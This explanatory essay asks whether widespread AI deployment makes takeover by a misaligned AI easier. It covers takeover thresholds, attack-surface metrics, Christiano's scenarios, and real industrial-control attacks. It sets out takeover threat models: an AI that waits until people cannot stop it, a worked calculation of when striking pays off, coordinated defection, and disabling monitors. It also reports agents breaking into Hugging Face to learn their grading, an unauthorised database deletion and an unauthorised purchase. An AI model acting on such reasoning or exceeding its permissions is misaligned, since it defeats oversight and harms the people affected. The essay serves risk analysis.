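# Widespread AI deployment as an attack surface for misaligned AI

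## What "takeover requirement" and "attack surface" mean

Companies, governments and utilities increasingly let AI systems do work that people used to do, from writing software to approving payments. AI safety researchers disagree about how this affects the risk that an AI system with unwanted aims will seize power from people. Wide adoption could make a takeover easier because software would control more of the world's equipment, but it could also make one harder because defenders would have AI too.

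Suppose the same AI system, with the same skills and the same unwanted aim, operates in two imaginary countries. The first runs on paper and human staff. A clerk signs for each freight shipment, a bank officer releases each large payment, and a substation worker cuts a power line when the power company phones. The AI system can forge letters and imitate voices, but it must fool or win over one person after another to get anything done. In the second country, AI agents schedule the freight, release the payments and balance the power grid. If the system gets into their software, it can skip most of the persuading. But it also faces AI monitors, which the first country lacks, that check logins and instructions at any hour.

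An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as code, accounts and other software. For example, an agent might open an airline's site, pay for a ticket and file the receipt, whereas a chatbot that isn't an agent might only suggest a flight.

### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways this can happen unintentionally. Developers may give a system a goal that only approximates what they want, and the system then pursues that goal instead. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

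A misaligned system can be weak, as the coin agent shows. Misalignment also differs from misuse. If a person orders an AI system to attack a rival and it complies, that is misuse, because the system is doing what its user intends.

Takeover means AI systems gaining power over human affairs that humans can no longer reverse. The literature more often uses the overlapping term "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their definition therefore includes some reversible cases, which do not count as takeover. In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues sort cases by severity and by how hard they are to stop. (Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive people and pursue misaligned goals.) "Bounded" loss of control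 does great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the main example. A takeover that left everyone alive but no human in charge fits neither category well, and the playbook excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain.

Researchers have written little about how any of this would unfold. Stix and colleagues assessed 40 loss-of-control scenarios and found only 12 concrete enough to plot. Experts also disagree about whether the severe scenarios are plausible. According to Bengio and colleagues, some take the possibility of extinction seriously, while others argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

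### The takeover requirement

The takeover requirement is the least capability a misaligned AI would need to take over, given the state of the world. If A is the AI's capability, W is the state of the world, and R(W) is the takeover requirement, then takeover is within reach when A is at least as great as R(W). AI developers raise A by building better models, while everyone else changes R(W), mostly without thinking about it. A firm can lower R(W) by connecting a warehouse to the internet, and a bank can raise it by adding a check on large transfers. A utility can lower it by giving up the ability to run its plant by hand when the software fails or the staff cannot trust it.

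A toy example with invented numbers shows how R(W) can change while A stays the same. Suppose a misaligned AI wants to black out a region, which is far short of takeover but easier to quantify. Ten substations supply the region, each has its own operator, and all ten must switch off together. The AI's only relevant skill is forging instructions, and each operator falls for a forgery half the time. If the operators judge independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Suppose the utility then puts all ten substations under one AI agent and keeps a single person to approve the switching orders. The misaligned AI now has to fool only that person, so it succeeds half the time with the same skill.

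Before the change, an AI had to be able to fool each of the ten operators about 93% of the time to have an even chance of success, since 0.933¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. After the change, it has to be able to fool one operator 50% of the time.

Next the utility installs an AI monitor that intercepts four in five forgeries. The chance of a blackout falls to one in ten. Even a perfect forger would get through only one time in five, so to have even odds the AI would now need some other ability, such as disabling the monitor. R(W) fell with the previous purchase and rose with this one, although the attacker stayed the same.

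Approving the switching orders is a human approval step, which means the action cannot proceed until a person agrees to it or carries it out. Ten such steps protected the region well only because the operators judged separately. If the utility had replaced the operators with ten copies of one AI model, a forgery that fooled one copy would probably have fooled the others. This would be a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, such as the same model or supplier.

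Capability has several dimensions, so R(W) is better thought of as a set of sufficient combinations of abilities than as a single threshold. Automation might reduce the persuasion a misaligned AI needs while increasing the hacking it needs. Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that bear on loss of control, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and a system's ability to create and maintain copies of itself. They report no agreement on which combination would suffice or at what level, so current knowledge doesn't support a precise figure for the requirement.

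Meeting the takeover requirement also doesn't mean that a takeover will happen. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a world in which a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could get, enough resources, access and authorisation to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, and without one the world stays vulnerable but control isn't lost. People could create such a state by placing capable systems in sensitive jobs with broad powers, or an AI system could create it by widening its own access. Apollo Research expects that the two may work in combination.

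### Attack surface, and why counting devices misleads

"Attack surface" is a computer security term for all the points at which a person or another program can enter, influence or misuse a system. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing versions of a system by their "attack opportunities" instead of their known bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) developed the idea into a formal measure in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, and Manadhata and Wing (2011) published a journal article on it, *An Attack Surface Metric*.

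The measure starts from three lists:

- M, the entry and exit points: the parts of a program that take in data from outside or send data out.
- C, the channels through which outsiders connect, such as a network socket.
- I, the stored data that both the system and an outsider can reach, such as configuration files.

Each item on a list then gets a weight, equal to its damage potential divided by the attacker's effort. For an entry point, damage potential depends on the privileges an attacker would gain by exploiting it, and effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. The attack surface is the three sums of these weights:

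⟨ Σ damage/effort over M, Σ damage/effort over C, Σ damage/effort over I ⟩

Manadhata and colleagues tried this on real programs, including Wu-FTPD, a file transfer server. They gave full control of the machine a damage score of 5 and an ordinary user's privileges a 3. They scored effort as 1 if an attacker needed no login and 3 if they needed an ordinary login. Of Wu-FTPD's 119 entry and exit points, 39 ran with full control and needed no login, so each weighed 5 (5 ÷ 1). They made up about a third of the points and half of the total score, 195 out of 392.33. Another 14 ran with ordinary privileges behind a login, so each weighed 1 (3 ÷ 3), and together they contributed less than 4% of the score.

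This is why Manadhata and colleagues call a plain count naive and misleading, and the same objection applies to societies as well as programs. A city might have 50,000 parking sensors that can only report whether a space is free, and one account that can open every breaker on the local grid. An intruder could do far more with the account, even though the sensors outnumber it 50,000 to one. The account is a lever, meaning a deployed system that gives whoever controls it an effect on the world.

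A device count also leaves out what the devices have in common. Ten thousand machines that accept updates from one supplier may give an intruder one very valuable entry point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI-related failures might threaten civilisation, distinguishes two mechanisms that people often confuse. In common-mode failure, a shared weakness brings down several services under similar conditions. In propagation, a problem in one service causes a problem in another. Both can occur at once, but services that fail at the same time have not necessarily caused each other's failures.

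The weighted measure is better than a count, but its limits matter more for a society than for a file server. The weights are a matter of judgement. When Manadhata and colleagues varied theirs, the ranking of two file servers flipped. Under one set of weights, Wu-FTPD scored higher than ProFTPD on entry and exit points (444.6 to 349.7), and under another it scored lower (1672.1 to 1785.3). A large surface implies that an attacker could exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and to greater effect, but it does not imply that there are many flaws.

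The measure also makes no assumptions about the attacker's abilities, and its effort term covers only the access rights an attacker must acquire. A guard who notices the intruder five minutes later does not change the score. Attack surface and takeover requirement can therefore change independently. In the blackout example, the blackout became easier to cause when the utility cut the number of people an attacker had to fool from ten to one. It became harder to cause when the utility added the monitor, even though the monitor was one more piece of software that someone might attack.

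### What a deployed system can reach

A deployed AI agent starts with some of the access that an outside attacker would have to work for, because its owner gave it accounts and tools to do its job. If that agent is misaligned, the owner has already supplied part of the effort in the formula above. The same applies to redirection, which means turning an AI agent or machine already at work for someone else to a new purpose, because whoever redirects an agent gains its access.

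Stix and colleagues break this access into three factors. They chose factors outside the AI system because researchers cannot yet say which capabilities would lead to loss of control, or at what level, but an organisation can check what it has connected an agent to.

**Deployment context** is a system's intended use together with the place where it operates. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that takes part in the army's targeting are both military systems, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. There, a malfunction would do severe harm, and complexity and lack of time make it more likely to cascade before anyone can respond. Examples of high-stakes contexts are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself.

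**Affordances** are the resources and channels an AI system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code. Apollo Research earlier distinguished them from a system's "absolute capabilities", the full range of behaviour it could exhibit. For example, a system may be able to write a persuasive email but have no means of sending it.

**Permissions** are what a deployed AI system is authorised to do. A system with access to a social media site might be permitted to read posts but not to publish them. A system needs both access to the site and permission to publish before it can post there.

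The gap between permissions and affordances matters greatly for a misaligned AI, because a limit that exists only as an instruction works only if the system obeys it. Stix and colleagues give two examples from 2025. An AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought an item when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although it had been trained to ask for consent before purchases. They class both as "deviation", too minor and too easily contained to count as loss of control. Still, each agent could exceed its permissions because it had the affordances to do so.

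The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar factors under the heading of deployment environments: criticality (the importance of the systems the AI interacts with), access (roughly what the Playbook calls affordances) and permissions. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent with access to cloud computing has chances to create new computing resources or copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), while a customer-service chatbot does not. The similarity between the two lists is weak evidence that either is right, because Stix, the Playbook's lead author, also belonged to the report's writing group. Bengio and colleagues add that the factors they list change over time, because competition and the hope of an early lead push organisations to deploy AI in more sensitive places and to spend less on restricting it.

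### Two opposed claims

Deployment on that scale changes what both defenders and attackers can use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, includes research questions on how AI amplifies existing attacks and what new defences its deployment brings. There are therefore two opposing claims about the takeover requirement, one that widespread deployment lowers it and the other that widespread deployment raises it.

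AI systems deployed to monitor banks, power grids and hospitals would help people detect intrusions sooner and restore services faster, so a misaligned AI would need more capability to take over.

If a deployed agent, vehicle or control system acts on software commands, a misaligned AI could redirect it without anyone's consent. Deploying such systems therefore lowers the takeover requirement.

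## The argument that an automated society is easier to seize

The case that deployment lowers the takeover requirement rests on three premises:

1. People give AI systems control of important parts of society before they know that those systems are safe.
2. A large enough share of those systems would act for a misaligned AI, either because they have the same aims or because it can redirect them.
3. People could not detect this and reverse it in time.

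If all three hold, a misaligned AI could take over with less capability than it would need in a society that runs on human staff.

That comparison also assumes that the defences that come with automation don't make a takeover harder by more than the new levers make it easier. A very capable AI might satisfy all three premises and still have found it even easier to seize a country that runs on paper.

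### Christiano's version of the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published an early version of this argument in 2019. He expected AI systems to take on a growing share of the work of companies, police forces, governments and armies, and he described two ways this could go badly. In the first, society gets better at pursuing goals that only resemble what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to steer it. For example, trial and error can teach an AI system to win a person's vote, because the result is quick to measure, but it cannot as easily teach the system to help that person decide well.

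In the other scenario, training produces some systems that seek to expand their own influence. While they are weak, they behave well because being useful is the best way to gain influence. Christiano argued that society would eventually pass a point beyond which it could not recover from a correlated automation failure. After that, an influence-seeking system might gain more from a breakdown than from cooperating. He thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could expose other systems to conditions absent from their training. The breakdown might also be bloodless, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing obeys it.

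Christiano did not specify which systems would have to fail. Losing the armed forces might be necessary, or losing power and water might be enough, and the answer affects how much automation is dangerous. The systems also may not turn on people, because those with the most influence would have the most to lose from a breakdown and might police each other. Many heads of government could attempt a coup, for instance, but few would be better off afterwards. That example is only partly reassuring, because in China's Warlord Era many military commanders did seize power for themselves without any binding agreement to act together.

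*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes more fully how much AI people might deploy before anything goes wrong. In this scenario, AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring, because events are too fast and complicated for people to follow. People would therefore have to trust the AI monitors as well.

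Christiano's optimistic futures also include a stage at which AI systems acting together could take over, but in those futures people don't enter it until they have good grounds to believe the systems wouldn't try. He called his conclusions speculative and gave the bad outcomes a probability of "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. He also thought people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system that existed in early 2023 had turned on them at once.

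A single misbehaving AI poses little threat in an automated society, because other AI systems would oppose it or alert people. The danger is that many systems misbehave together. Christiano compared this to a revolt, which makes sense to join only if enough others do. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 AI systems run a country and a takeover succeeds if 60 of them take part. A misaligned system will stay obedient if it expects ten others to join, but will take part if it expects 80 to. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so the same systems could remain obedient for years or all defect.

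If further automation cuts the number of systems needed from 60 to 15, a much smaller group can trigger misbehavior in the rest. Christiano suggested that a war could also trigger it by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems, and that seeing other systems misbehave could have the same effect. Systems that developers built in the same way are more likely to start misbehaving together.

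### Why a misaligned AI might wait

A misaligned AI that seizes one server reveals its misalignment. Its operators restore the server, and its developer trains it not to do that again. Christiano pointed out that this training could teach the system not to misbehave, or only not to misbehave when people are likely to catch it, and he didn't know which was more likely. Both lessons lead to the same behavior while people remain in control, so a long record of good service rules out an AI that misbehaves even when it is likely to be caught, but not one that waits until people can no longer stop it.

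Deployment gives a patient system a reason to delay a takeover attempt, because its chance of success grows as people connect more equipment. Suppose continued obedience is worth 1 to the system, a successful takeover is worth 10, and failure or replacement is worth 0. An attempt is then better than obedience only if its chance of success is above 10%. If the chance is 20% today and will be 60% after two years of deployment, an attempt now is worth 2 and an attempt later is worth 6.

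But developers often replace their models. If the system has an 80% chance of being replaced within two years, waiting is worth only 1.2 (0.2 × 6), so the system does better to act now. Frequent replacement therefore weakens the case for waiting, unless the successors have the same aim.

People's best opportunity to prevent an AI takeover may pass long before any system attempts one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, uses "point of no return" for the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks efforts to slow AI development or keep AI out of positions of power.

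On that day, the AI cannot yet take over, because its capability A is still below the requirement R(W). But A keeps rising, R(W) may keep falling, and people can no longer do much about either. They could therefore lose the chance to prevent a takeover before there is any plot to detect.

### Seizure, handover and gradual disempowerment

To seize a system is to take control of it against the wishes of the people who run it. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* presents a different picture, in which people hand over control willingly. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and the essay belongs to a series in which individual authors give their own views.)

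People are handing control to AI because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI system from DeepMind to cut its server-cooling energy by 40%. Developers now routinely let their models write and run code, often with little oversight. Safety researchers once debated how strictly developers would isolate advanced AI, and some assumed that nobody would connect it to the open internet.

The essay's main inference is that people would put the most trust in the AI most able to threaten humanity, because it would also be the most capable one available. Companies connect the most capable AI to whatever makes money or saves lives, so by the time an AI is dangerous, it's probably already running parts of the economy.

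This inference depends on how fast AI improves. A new model could be much more capable than the older ones that hospitals and utilities have tested and approved, in which case the dangerous system would not be the one running the equipment. Christiano similarly conceded in 2019 that broad deployment becomes less likely the faster AI improves.

People who hand control to AI systems may still be able to withdraw it. The handover becomes a takeover if the systems use that control to gain power that people cannot take back. MIRI expects control to become harder to withdraw as society comes to depend on AI.

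*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does most of the work, people lose wages and spending power, and strikes lose their force. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

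In the milder scenario, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Either could happen even if each AI system does what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough.

The takeover requirement doesn't measure this risk, because the risk doesn't depend on a misaligned AI reaching any particular level of ability. But if companies and governments have already removed people from jobs where they might have refused an order, a misaligned AI that appears later has fewer people to get past.

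### What deployment supplies and what it leaves out

RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, has examined what an AI would need in order to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that pathogens or very potent greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone, though this would be immensely difficult to bring about.

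The team identified four conditions and concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. Deployment supplies them unevenly:

| What the AI would need | Whether deployment supplies it |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | No. Putting a system to work gives it access, not this aim. |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, to the extent that people connect those systems to AI or to software that an AI can enter. |
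| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | Partly. Automation reduces the number of helpers needed, but AI monitors may make hiding harder. |
| The ability to carry on without people | Only if machines can also repair, power and supply themselves. |

Deployment contributes most to an AI's control of physical systems. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a press account of the RAND study, lists this condition as integration with "key cyber-physical systems", meaning machinery under computer control. It also reports that the danger depends on whether an AI has enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. People can grant or withhold both.

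Vermeer's team studied extinction, and takeover would require less. A misaligned AI could take over to pursue some other aim, without intending to kill anyone. It could also keep people running power stations and factories, so it would not have to survive without them at first. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to the study that once people had lost control, an AI would be in no hurry and could take its time acquiring whatever it still lacked. Obstacles to extinction are therefore only partly reassuring about takeover.

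An AI would still need to conceal its actions and win over whoever could stop it.

### Whether slow adoption defeats the first premise

The strongest objection is that people will not give AI control of important systems until they have good reason to trust it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world about as much and as slowly as electricity did, over decades.

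Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on high-stakes uses comes from a list of about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these applications relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay largely to safety. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Regulators slow adoption further, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

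Ordinary use was also light. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge of the AI they do adopt. Companies can audit it, restrict its access and build in automatic stops, and they have a commercial reason to do so because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors. A system would have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would never be given a more important job.

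Trials in minor jobs would screen out careless or over-literal systems, but a misaligned AI that behaves well until it can take control would pass them all. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, noting that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it. Their objection therefore depends on detection methods keeping up with AI's ability to deceive. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although weapons are among the most powerful tools a misaligned AI could acquire.

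Competition could also make firms less cautious. MIRI imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that examines every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the AI blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure across the economy, and say firms with strict human oversight might be unable to compete.

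Financial markets are also a counterexample. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated high-speed trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds the example of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

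Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happened partly because a feed's harms are harder to trace to an algorithm than a crash is to a car. A misaligned AI that waited before acting would be even harder to catch this way, since it would cause no accidents to trace in the meantime, and meanwhile competition would reward the companies that trusted it most.

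AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If that happens, the record of electricity or sepsis tools would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will be adopted.

Events in 2026 have tested the expectation of caution most directly at AI companies. In the summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September by AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security specialists that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately, and they say that known methods would have prevented the break-in.

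This counts against the idea that commercial incentives alone will make companies careful. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough in it. But the agents were not running a hospital or a power grid, so the incident is weak evidence about how much control AI has over physical infrastructure.

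Unreliability still holds back adoption in work where errors have serious consequences. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports on a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged. Narayanan still expected the main effects of AI to take decades when he spoke to Mounk in 2026 (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*), though this is a forecast, not a measurement of adoption.

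The two camps are closer on what people should do. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, but that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.

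If alignment is unsolved, then whenever people give AI control today, they do so before knowing that it is safe. The first premise then depends on how much control they give and over what. AI companies have already given agents enough access to cause serious incidents, while most evidence of restraint comes from fields such as medicine, insurance, criminal justice and transport.

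## What connected devices and industrial controls have already shown

Companies and households connected a lot of equipment to networks long before AI agents could run it. Attackers have tried to misuse that equipment for about two decades, and their results are some guide to what happens when software can reach a society's machinery.

### Why people connected the equipment

Industrial control systems are the computers and networks that run facilities such as power grids, waterworks and factories. Programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and operate pumps and valves, do much of the work. Operators once kept these systems separate from each other and off the internet. They relied on obscurity for protection, according to *Time-to-Lie* (2024), a study of decoy control systems. Hammer writes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that thirty years ago,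 anyone who wanted to change how a plant dosed its chemicals had to walk into the building.

Remote access saves money. An operator can check a waterworks from home, a manufacturer can service a machine from another state, and a crew of two can run a plant that used to need six people. Many pumping stations and substations have no staff, and a mobile connection may be the only practical link to these sites. Makers of household cameras, video recorders and routers connected their products for convenience, and often shipped every unit with the same password.

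Modbus, the most widespread protocol for industrial sensors and machines, has no built-in security, so any device that can reach a Modbus controller over the network can send it commands. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a report for the security company Bitsight, notes that secure versions of almost every such protocol exist but few operators use them. One reason is that the hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years.

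### How many control systems are exposed

Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected equipment, found about 134,000 exposed hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, roughly 4% more than in 2024. Almost a third were in the United States (*2026 State of the Internet*, 2026). Umbelino's count is higher, at around 180,000 unique internet addresses a month during 2025 that responded to at least one of 15 industrial protocols.

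Neither figure is a reliable count of real machines. Addresses in this field change often, so one device may appear under several. Some of the apparent devices are honeypots, decoys that researchers and defenders put online to attract attackers. *Rouxii* (2026) cites a census of about 150,000 exposed systems, of which an estimated one in five or so were decoys or otherwise anomalous. If the same share applied to the Censys figure, about 107,000 real systems would remain. But *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) points out that scanners also misclassify real devices as decoys. Scans of the public internet also miss equipment reachable only through a private network.

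Like any device count, these totals don't show what each machine controls. The owner may also be hard to find. About 70% of the hosts that Censys found are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration often names the phone company, so a researcher who discovers an exposed pump may have no way to warn the utility that runs it.

Exposure is no longer growing quickly. Across the 13 protocols that Umbelino has followed longest, exposure peaked in January 2025 and then stayed near 170,000. Censys looked at four types of device that Iranian hackers had targeted or shown interest in, and exposure of all four fell between June 2025 and March 2026, by 2.8% to 30.9%.

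### Mirai and its successors

A botnet is a network of infected devices that one operator can command together. Mirai, the best-known botnet of household devices, appeared in August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs its growth from its distinctive traffic at 4.7 million monitored internet addresses.

Each device infected with Mirai searched the internet for others and tried to log in with passwords from a short list, most of them factory defaults. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling about every 76 minutes. It then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices and briefly reached 600,000 in November 2016. Most of the devices that researchers could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers.

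These were among the weakest computers on the internet, but together they could send enough traffic to overwhelm well-defended websites. An attack on Krebs on Security, a journalist's site, exceeded 600 gigabits per second, and the web host OVH reported one of more than 1 terabit per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Other attacks hit a Liberian telecoms company and Dyn, whose servers help browsers find websites. By February 2017 the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. The number of infected devices in one Colombian network fell by 98.5%, which suggests that some network operators had intervened.

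Mirai's successors are larger. Microsoft reported that in October 2025 a Mirai-type botnet called Aisuru hit a single target with 15.7 terabits of traffic per second from more than 500,000 IP addresses. In January 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that another botnet, Kimwolf, had infected more than two million devices, many of them cheap TV boxes.

Botnets like these are still mostly useful for sending traffic. Cameras can help knock a website offline, but they can't open a valve. They also draw too little electricity for an attacker to disturb the grid by switching them on and off, which researchers fear might be possible with heaters and air conditioners. Two million devices of this kind can do only a few things, so they lower the takeover requirement much less than you would expect from their number.

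### Attacks on physical plant

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet. Stuxnet took over the software engineers used to program the controllers, so, as Umbelino explains, its instructions arrived in already trusted sessions. It made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed readings recorded during normal running. Outside analysts put the loss at about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced over the following months.

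The false readings delayed the response because the staff had no reason to suspect sabotage. Such tampering continues. According to Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, a US government advisory of April 2026 recorded attackers altering the information on operators' displays, but no catastrophic failure.

In December 2015 intruders took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The automated controls took far longer to repair, and the distributors ran parts of their networks manually for months. A year later, malware called Industroyer cut power to part of Kyiv. It could send commands in the grid's own protocols, so it needed less human direction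 than the first attack. Engineers again restored supply by hand, this time in little more than an hour.

In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to target safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. These controllers shut machinery down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. If the attackers had disabled them unnoticed, a later fault or attack could have caused an explosion or a toxic release. Instead, the intrusion triggered the safety system, which shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt, partly because the attackers made a mistake.

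On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers used factory passwords to get into many of the controllers and wrecked them. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software stopped a program designed to destroy data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the attackers to Russia's security service, while two security companies named a different group.

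The attackers did more harm at a smaller heating plant, which serves 50,000 people. They reached it from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment at about seven in the morning. Half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. No customer lost heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way that day, staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake. Other attacks may also have been mistaken for ordinary breakdowns, although a catastrophe would be much harder to overlook.

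One candidate for the most serious case of 2026 came in July, when attackers targeted more than 100 internet-connected systems at American waterworks, according to a government statement quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. Attackers also changed passwords to lock operators out. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says this led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

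In October, attackers remotely triggered the defrost function on refrigerators at hundreds of French supermarkets, and some units reached 50°C overnight. The economy minister said the attack had affected about 700 food distribution sites, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. One retail group expected to lose several million euros, according to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*. The group said the attack had affected a contractor that managed its stores' refrigeration. Danfoss, the Danish maker of some of the controllers, said most of them were old models that no longer received updates.

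The water attacks were more dangerous to health, but the French attack is closer to what a takeover would require because it caused the same physical damage at hundreds of places in one night.

### Why catastrophe has not followed

None of these attacks brought down a country's essential services for long, and Hammer reports that no cyberattack has ever blacked out the US grid. Five factors may explain why the damage has been limited even though more than 100,000 control systems are exposed, but they would not all restrain a capable misaligned AI equally well.

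Some attackers have gained access to infrastructure without using it to cause damage. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. Governments may hold back because they fear retaliation, and criminals because they usually want money. But the attackers in the Polish case set out to destroy equipment in freezing weather, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Russian-backed saboteurs are increasingly trying to cause physical disasters.

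A misaligned AI may have less to fear from retaliation, since it has no cities or citizens to protect. It might still hold back for the reason Christiano gave, that an early attempt would expose it. It would then behave much like the hackers in the American networks, and years without an attack would not show that it lacked the means.

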